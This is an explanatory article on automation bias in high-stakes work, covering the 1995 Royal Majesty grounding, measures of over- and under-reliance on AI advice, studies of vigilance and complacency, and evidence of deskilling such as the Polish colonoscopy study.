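# Automation bias in high-stakes work and how frontline workers can shape AI tools

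## What automation bias is and why frontline workers matter to it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. The output may be a recommendation, a score or a position on a map. It may also be the absence of an alarm, which a worker may take as proof that nothing is wrong. Researchers first studied the problem in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals, public offices and other workplaces where people act on what a computer shows them. People miss the machine's errors largely because it is usually right.

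### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At 22:25 on June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in clear weather and calm seas, and its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. The accident injured nobody, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. In its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the navigation error to soon after the ship left Bermuda.

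About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's speed and compass heading, without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the bridge console. The autopilot took its position from this receiver. The receiver's maker, Raytheon, had programmed it to flag such data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to check for the flag. So the autopilot steered by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest, and the map on the console still showed the Royal Majesty on its planned track.

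The bridge had other safeguards, but the ones in regular use drew on the same bad data. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both now used the same speed and compass readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was cross-checking deliberately. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At its usual 3 metres, it might have warned the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

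On the last evening, the crew began to get evidence from sources other than the navigation display. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston lanes. He couldn't identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but he accepted it as the buoy because the display showed the ship on track. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. He would have seen Nantucket on the radar if he had switched it from its 6-mile to its 12-mile range.

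### Complacency, omission and commission

The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". Their conduct included several distinct failures, which researchers have since given separate names.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated task less than its real failure rate warrants. In one case, three watch officers read coordinates off a GPS screen for more than a day without noticing the letters on it that marked those coordinates as unreliable. They testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them before.

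An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Earlier GPS trouble on the ship had usually set off the position alarm, so the crew had some reason to expect it to sound if the signal was bad. This time the alarm did not sound, and nobody checked for a problem. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the aviation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. The crew had come to use the backup alarm as their main source and had stopped reading the main indicator.

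A commission error is following a wrong output when other available evidence contradicts it or would have exposed it. The chief officer made one when he accepted the buoy based on the display. The second officer made a clearer one when he held his course despite the lights and discoloured water.

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues included all three ideas in the formal definition they wrote for cockpit research, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes in full. The definition describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut) and names omission and commission errors as the results. Researchers still disagree on whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35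 studies, describes the dispute and then uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The Royal Majesty case is a good reason to distinguish them. A loud, continuous alarm in the chart room would probably have drawn attention to the unread screen, but it is less clear whether it would have helped an officer who heard every one of his lookouts' reports and still preferred the map.

One accident cannot show how common these problems are. Investigators knew how the voyage ended, and they had no record of the voyages on which the same habits did no harm. The GPS had worked well on the ship for three and a half years. Not everything that went wrong that night was automation bias. The officer breached standing orders by reporting a buoy to the master without having seen it, whatever he believed about the display.

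### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Workers can also rely on automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named both failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they traced most often to false alarms. False alarms can outnumber correct ones partly because dangerous conditions can be rare. Suppose that a dangerous condition is present in 1 case out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches 99% of real cases and sounds by mistake in only 1% of the others. In 100,000 cases it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. A worker who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the real cases it was installed to catch. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without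 due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

Later research on computer advice uses plainer words, and they depend on whether the advice was right.

| | The worker accepts the advice | The worker rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A worker overrides a tool by acting against its recommendation, and an override can fall in either cell of the right-hand column. Within over-reliance, researchers single out negative consultation, in which a person drops a correct first judgement because of the tool's wrong advice, causing damage that would not have happened without the tool.

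Over-reliance (accepting a tool's bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting its good advice) are separate errors, and a person can make both with the same tool on the same day. A change that reduces one may increase the other. For example, a warning label that makes doctors doubt every recommendation will reduce over-reliance, but it may leave patients worse off if the recommendations are mostly sound. Any test of a remedy for automation bias therefore needs to measure both errors.

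The best-known work on under-reliance examines how people respond after seeing a machine make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some saw how their own forecasts had done, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the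 same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the paper is often cited as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms, which it does not show. In their own studies, people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings can both hold if people start with a good opinion of the machine and lower it sharply once they see it fail. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, an early hint that some control over a tool affects how people rely on it. The participants in the 2015 studies were mostly young adults in a university laboratory or paid volunteers online, with a few dollars at stake, so the results may not carry over to a hospital ward or a ship's bridge.

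### From cockpits to language models

Most of the early evidence came from aviation. In its report on the Royal Majesty, the NTSB cited its own investigations of airliner crews who had failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight, going back to a 1972 crash near Miami, as well as 1990s experiments on complacency and biased decisions. Research later extended to medicine with clinical decision support, software that checks prescriptions, reads heart traces or marks suspicious areas on a scan. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both omission and commission errors when the software's alerts were missing or wrong. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors sharply, which is why hospitals keep using such systems. *Black Box Warning* (2023) recounts a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular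 heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The same article predicted that language models would produce similar errors in medicine, and a randomised trial has since confirmed this. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026), physicians in the trial who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

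The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the broadest current assessment, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from intensive care, and the report says that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report also discusses deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. One possible remedy the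 report lists is making users think slowly and deliberately. Designers call this cognitive forcing when they build it into the tool, for example by having people record their own answer before they see the machine's.

### The people who act on the output

Operational decisions are those people make in the course of their work. A triage nurse decides which patient a doctor sees first, a police officer decides whether to stop a person whom a camera system has matched to a watch list, and a social worker decides whether a call about a child needs a visit that day. Such decisions are high-stakes when a mistake can cost someone their life, health, liberty or family. A hospital board choosing software can take months and change its mind, but people making operational decisions are often under time pressure. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had little more than ten minutes between hearing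 a report of blue and white water and reaching the shoal.

In most of this work the machine is a decision support tool, software that recommends, scores, ranks or warns while a person decides. (The Royal Majesty's autopilot also steered.) The frontline worker is the person who acts on the output in direct contact with patients, the public or the equipment, and this position brings two roles.

One role of frontline workers is to be the last check on the tool. Employers and lawmakers rely heavily on this role, often assuming that a person will catch the tool's mistakes. Automation bias undermines that assumption, and Romeo and Conti cite legal research which finds that European rules on data protection and AI do not adequately address the bias, despite their emphasis on human oversight.

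Workers' other role is to notice what the tool misses, but what they know is of little use unless it is passed on. The lookouts, who had no screen to consult, noticed the lights and the water. They told the second officer, but he did not pass on their reports, and nobody mentioned the lights to the master when he came to the bridge shortly afterwards.

Some of what went wrong on the ship was outside the control of anyone on watch. The cruise line had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, the installer had left its external alarm unconnected, and the owner had not bought the training that STN Atlas offered. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB asked for formal training, better watchkeeping, periodic reviews of officers' performance and safer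 cable routing. It also sent the manufacturers separate recommendations on design. It did not ask the cruise line to find out from its officers how the equipment worked in daily use.

Workers can have a say in their tools in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the employer disagrees. In some countries they act through a works council, which a firm's employees elect and which has legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. An employer that informs workers tells them what a tool does and when it will arrive, and need not wait for an answer. An employer that consults them asks for their views before it decides, but may then go ahead regardless. Under co-determination, the employer cannot act on a matter without the worker representatives' agreement or a binding ruling. In bargaining, a union and an employer negotiate a written agreement that binds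 both. In participatory design, workers and developers design the tool together and share the decisions about it. On the Royal Majesty, this might have meant an officer telling the installer that nobody could read the GPS screen from the console.

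## How over-reliance is measured

Nobody can know what the second officer of the Royal Majesty would have done without the map display. Experimenters can see what people would do without a machine by having them decide twice, once before they see its output and once after. Psychologists first used this judge–advisor design to study how people take advice from one another. Studies with an AI as the advisor increased sharply around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

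*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment, in which 200 paid online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They read a review, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used this kind of design.

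The first judgement and the advice may each be right or wrong. The numbers in this table come from the worked example below, which has 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The first judgement is right** | The two agree, and the right answer normally stands (720 cases) | Keeping the first answer is appropriate reliance; switching is over-reliance and a negative consultation (80 cases) |
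| **The first judgement is wrong** | Switching is appropriate reliance; keeping the first answer is under-reliance (180 cases) | The two agree, and the error normally stands (20 cases) |

Researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the tool agree from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, so Schemmer and colleagues exclude those cases. Other researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that used each approach and two that used a third, so two papers that report a rate of "over-reliance" may have counted different things.

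### Rates and what they are shares of

The rate of negative consultations is the share of cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts, within the 6–11% range of earlier medical studies. Such rates are low partly because the error can occur only when the tool is wrong and the person is initially right, and most cases don't meet both conditions.

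The choice of cases can greatly change the result. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had teams of experienced trivia players answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, but 64.5% when one AI teammate had agreed with their wrong first answer.

A simpler measure is the switch rate, the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. It shows how much influence a tool has, but a high rate is good news only if people are mostly switching from wrong answers to right ones. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two directions with a pair of measures:

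- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which only the advice was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which only the person was right

Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and they need to be read together. Among Schemmer and colleagues' participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants still adopted wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as right advice, so they were mostly sticking to their own answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in tests for job candidates. It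 uses signal detection theory to separate skill at spotting errors from a general readiness to object.

Where the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk at 40%, the tool puts it at 60%, and the nurse settles on 55%. The weight given to the advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the nurse ignored the advice, and 1 means the nurse adopted it completely. The formula can't be used when the first estimate equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. It can also give values below 0 or above 1. Researchers often trim these to fit the range, which can hide the strongest reactions.

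Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as the generally rational weight to give well-meant, independent advice, and about 0.3 as the weight people typically give it. General practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI gave its advice an average weight of 0.54. None of these figures shows bias on its own, because the right weight depends on how good the advice is. If a tool's errors are typically half the size of a nurse's, and the two err independently, the best weight for the tool's advice is 0.8.

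### A worked example

Suppose a worker alone would get 800 of 1,000 cases right, the tool gets 900 right, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 720 cases (90% of 800), only the tool is right in 180 (90% of 200), only the worker is right in 80, and both are wrong in 20. Suppose also that the worker never changes an answer when the tool agrees with it.

The worker adopts the tool's advice in 90% of the 180 cases where only the tool is right, which adds 162 correct decisions. The worker also adopts the tool's wrong advice in 60% of the 80 cases where only the worker is right, which loses 48 correct decisions and keeps 32. The total is 720 + 162 + 32 = 914 correct decisions, more than either would get alone. Relative AI reliance is 0.9 and relative self-reliance is 0.4. The 48 negative consultations make up 4.8% of all cases, but 60% of the cases in which one could have happened.

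Now suppose that the worker adopts advice 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The worker keeps only 8 of the 80 right answers, and the score falls to 890. The hospital or agency would have done better to use the tool's answers alone. To match the tool's 900 while still adopting 90% of the right advice, the worker has to keep 18 of the 80. The worker therefore breaks even with the tool by adopting wrong advice in 62 of the 80 cases, or 77.5%.

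The worker who scores 890 both trusts the tool more and is worse at telling good advice from bad, so isolating the effect of that skill requires holding trust constant. The worker who scored 914 switched in 210 of the 260 disagreements. Someone who switched just as often, but in cases picked at random, would expect to score about 881. Changing the overall level of trust cannot make up the difference, because the expected score without any ability to tell good advice from bad is 800 plus 100 times the share of advice adopted, which reaches at most 900 when the worker always follows the tool. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, in yes-or-no decisions with a tool that does better than chance, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot be expected to beat the tool.

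When a tool is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise their score for appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was wrong in a quarter of trials. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because it found no sign that their effect on how often people followed the AI depended on whether the AI was right.

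### When following wrong advice is reasonable

In the example, the tool is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. A worker with nothing else to go on should follow it every time, even though this would lead to 80 negative consultations. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was sensible given how well the person and the AI could be expected to do. Accepting wrong advice is a sign of automation bias only if the worker could have found the error by checking other evidence.

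Grading by outcome can also lead to the wrong remedy. The worker who scored 890 would have scored ten more by following the tool every time, even though accepting wrong advice 72 times and rejecting right advice 18 times looks like clear over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a way to resolve it. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected result. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher, and the benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. They then calculate the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if it had to adopt the AI's advice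 exactly as often as the real person did.

Suppose that the evidence in each of the 1,000 cases is enough to settle who is right. The scores for two workers who each switch 210 times are then:

| | Worker who adopts 90% of right and 60% of wrong advice | Worker who switches at random |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (always follow the tool) | 900 | 900 |
| Benchmark (ideal decision-maker) | 980 | 980 |
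| Ideal decision-maker limited to 210 switches | 950 | 950 |
| Actual score | 914 | 881 |

The drop from 980 to 950 is the reliance loss, the number of cases lost by following the tool too often or too seldom. Both workers lose 30 cases this way. The remaining drop is the discrimination loss, the number lost by following the tool in the wrong cases, which is 36 for one worker and 69 for the other. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, 80 cases here, to compare experiments. They also score by payoff, which matters where a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

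By this definition, a person over-relies when they adopt the AI's advice in more disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. When the evidence is conclusive, the ideal rate is 69%, and both workers over-rely because they adopt the advice 81% of the time. If the case offered no evidence beyond the two answers, the ideal rate would be 100%, and the worker who switches at random would be under-relying. The same behaviour can therefore count as too much trust or too little, depending on the evidence available to the worker.

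Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so trusting it less overall would have helped very little. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. The study therefore had little chance of showing people improving on the AI.

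The benchmark is an estimate because, when every case is different, nobody can calculate exactly how much the evidence could have revealed. Guo and colleagues compute an upper bound, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, and a lower bound based on groups of similar cases. Their main results use the upper bound, which makes real people look worse, although they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The method covers only choices between two answers. It also measures only the results of decisions, so a nurse who defers to a better tool without examining the patient may score no worse for it, even though the hospital no longer has the independent check it is counting on.

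Later work compares the information that the person and the AI each use. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information is in the person's decisions but not in the AI's, and vice versa. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information it adds to what the person knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The penalty they study comes from counting the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor will be too confident if they read a blood test and then treat an AI's verdict based on the same test as separate confirmation. In their model, a weak AI whose evidence overlaps moderately with the person's leads to worse decisions than no AI.

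Overlap also weakens the worked example, which assumed independent errors. If the worker and the tool were both wrong in 80 cases instead of 20, with each as accurate as before, the worker could correct the tool in only 20 cases. A worker who still adopted 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice would then score 896, lower than the tool alone.

### Studies with no first judgement

Many workers see the software's answer before they record their own, so Schoeffer and colleagues study decisions in which the case and the advice appear together. They show that, for yes-or-no decisions, the tool's accuracy, the share of recommendations accepted and the final accuracy are enough to work out how often people accepted right and wrong advice. For the worker who scored 914, these figures are 90%, 95% and 91.4%. The worker accepted right advice in (90 + 95 + 91.4 − 100) / 2 = 88.2% of cases and wrong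 advice in 95 − 88.2 = 6.8%, or 68 cases. This calculation cannot separate the 48 negative consultations from the 20 errors that the worker would have made anyway. A comparison group working without the tool would show the tool's average effect on accuracy, but not which judgements it overturned.

Asking people for a first judgement can change how they behave. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, either with the AI's advice in view from the start or after giving their own prediction. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, so two-step experiments may understate over-reliance in workplaces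 where the advice is already on the screen. People may also stick to an answer they have just given, which would make these experiments overstate under-reliance.

### Error rates in the laboratory

Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of the 16 that each participant judged. They did this because few ordinary cases make a negative consultation possible. In the worked example, a person who judged 16 ordinary cases would see only about one such case on average.

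Selecting cases this way inflates any rate expressed as a share of all cases. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time and gives up 60% of the right answers that the tool contradicts. If the tool is wrong half the time, this worker makes 240 negative consultations per 1,000 cases. If the tool is wrong a tenth of the time, the same worker with the same habits makes 48.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid this problem, and a researcher could in principle combine them with a real tool's error rate to predict what will happen at work. That assumes people treat advice the same way however often it is wrong, and they probably don't. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on a highly skilled AI and under-relied on a less skilled one. The participants also differ from frontline workers, since in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed,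 they were novices, often paid online. A radiographer whose tool has been right for months has more reason to stop checking than a volunteer who meets an error in every second case. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the share of all decisions that go wrong through over-reliance and understate the share of a tool's errors that its users miss.

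## What automation does to attention and skill

In most experiments on computer advice, researchers show people each case and ask them to judge it. An omission error begins before any judgement, because nobody examines the case.

### How a failure goes unseen

Suppose a nurse watches the heart traces of eight patients on one screen. Without an alarm, the nurse has to look at the screen every minute or so. The hospital then installs software that sounds an alarm when a heart rhythm becomes dangerous. Now the nurse almost never sees anything on the screen that the alarm has not already announced, and drug rounds, phone calls and patients' questions still need attention. The nurse looks less and less often, probably without deciding to. One night the software misses a dangerous rhythm. The alarm stays silent, just as it does when all eight patients are well, so nothing draws the nurse back to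 the screen. The patient has to wait for the nurse's next look, which comes much later than it would have before the alarm was installed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested parts of this sequence in two experiments with 40 people. Participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

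While doing other tasks, people caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people tended to miss them when they had other work and the automation's reliability had stayed constant for a while. This is a problem for engineers, who normally aim for consistent performance. However, even at its higher reliability setting, the automation missed about one malfunction in eight, far more than an airline would accept.

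Real equipment may go months without failing. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to this, with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing that failure than at noticing malfunctions when they had no automation. More of them caught it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the system did equally well early and late. A third group, who watched a simple display for a rare signal, also got worse with time, so some of the decline is probably due to the difficulty of watching for something that rarely happens.

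In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a test in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample, so the result is weak evidence of how large the fall would be in routine screening.

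### An aid that causes omissions can still help

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a similar flight task. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

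| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events the aid handled correctly. They gave about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed, partly because they followed its wrong instructions. Overall, they gave about five more correct responses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Its abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of the events where the aid failed.

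The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how often an aid can fail before it stops being useful. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled well and reduced them by about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would disappear once it failed on about 20% of events. This estimate counts every event equally, but in a hospital one missed cardiac arrest could outweigh many correct responses to routine alerts.

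After the session, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Simple overtrust is therefore a poor explanation for their omissions, since anyone who believes that an aid misses almost one event in five has good reason to keep checking. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). Beliefs about reliability still had some influence, because students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. But the students gave these estimates afterwards and may not have held the same views while working.

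The experiment does not support one part of the nurse example, because any attention the students saved on the gauges did not visibly improve the rest of their work. Students with the aid watched the gauges less carefully, but they were no better at following the target with the joystick than those without it. They also found the experiment just as difficult and reported making as much effort.

### Two people watching the same machine

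In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person on watch helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring. The "pilot" also steered and pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" solved multiplication problems to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and working in a pair made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six. The actual pairs missed far more than that, and they followed about as many wrong instructions as students working alone.

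One possible reason, which Skitka had raised in advance, is social loafing, the finding that people often put less effort into a task when they share it. The two students also depended on the same aid, so both were likely to stop looking at the same moments. The co-pilots' arithmetic may also have distracted them. A parallel NASA study found that professional pilots flying in pairs made the same kinds of error, but it did not include pilots flying alone for comparison. An employer that adds a second checker therefore cannot assume that the second check is independent, particularly if both people wait for the same alarm.

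### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation. An investigator might say that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, then cite the missed failure as evidence of their complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that this replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into parts that researchers can measure. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong, and people can apply it to almost any accident.

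The objection is strong against accident reports that give "complacency" as the explanation and go no further, but weaker against the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues did infer complacency from missed failures, as the critics complain. However, they also compared conditions that could have produced the same results and did not. They found that people doing several tasks miss more of a machine's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies, and this finding holds whether or not the cause is called complacency.

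Defenders of the concept of complacency also reply that they can measure attention separately from error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did this in a simulated process plant by comparing the readings that people checked with the readings they needed to verify an aid's diagnosis. Someone who checks too few is complacent by this measure even if the aid is right. The approach also addresses the psychologist Neville Moray's related worry that even a person who divides their attention perfectly among many instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. A missed failure therefore does not prove that they were monitoring too little. To show complacency, a researcher has to specify how often the person should have looked.

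### Losing the practice needed for emergencies

Workers can start paying attention again as soon as they have reason to, but their skills may take longer to recover. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automating most of an operator's job. The operator still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but the operator gets less practice because the machine now does most of the work.

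Bainbridge added that the person who takes over often needs more skill than someone who ran the plant by hand, because the machine handles ordinary conditions and fails in unusual ones. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do so. She also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on skills they had learned by running it manually, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

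Bainbridge based the argument on what psychologists knew about memory and skill, and did not test it in an experiment. Evidence from aviation supports part of it. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator and found that recent practice mattered more to their precision than total experience. The study compared pilots with different amounts of practice. A more direct test is to measure the same people's unaided work before and after they start using a machine.

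### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) was the first such study in medicine to measure an outcome that matters to patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

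Four Polish centres introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done on days it was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

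The main difficulty is that the doctors' patients and working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and they did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison were examined. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier clinics had led to quicker examinations.

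Another result in the paper fits either explanation. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations *with* AI, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI made up for part of the decline it had caused. They add that the same effect may have lowered the unaided results in earlier randomised trials and so exaggerated the benefits of AI. But if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the AI would have raised detection by about three percentage points without harming doctors' skills.

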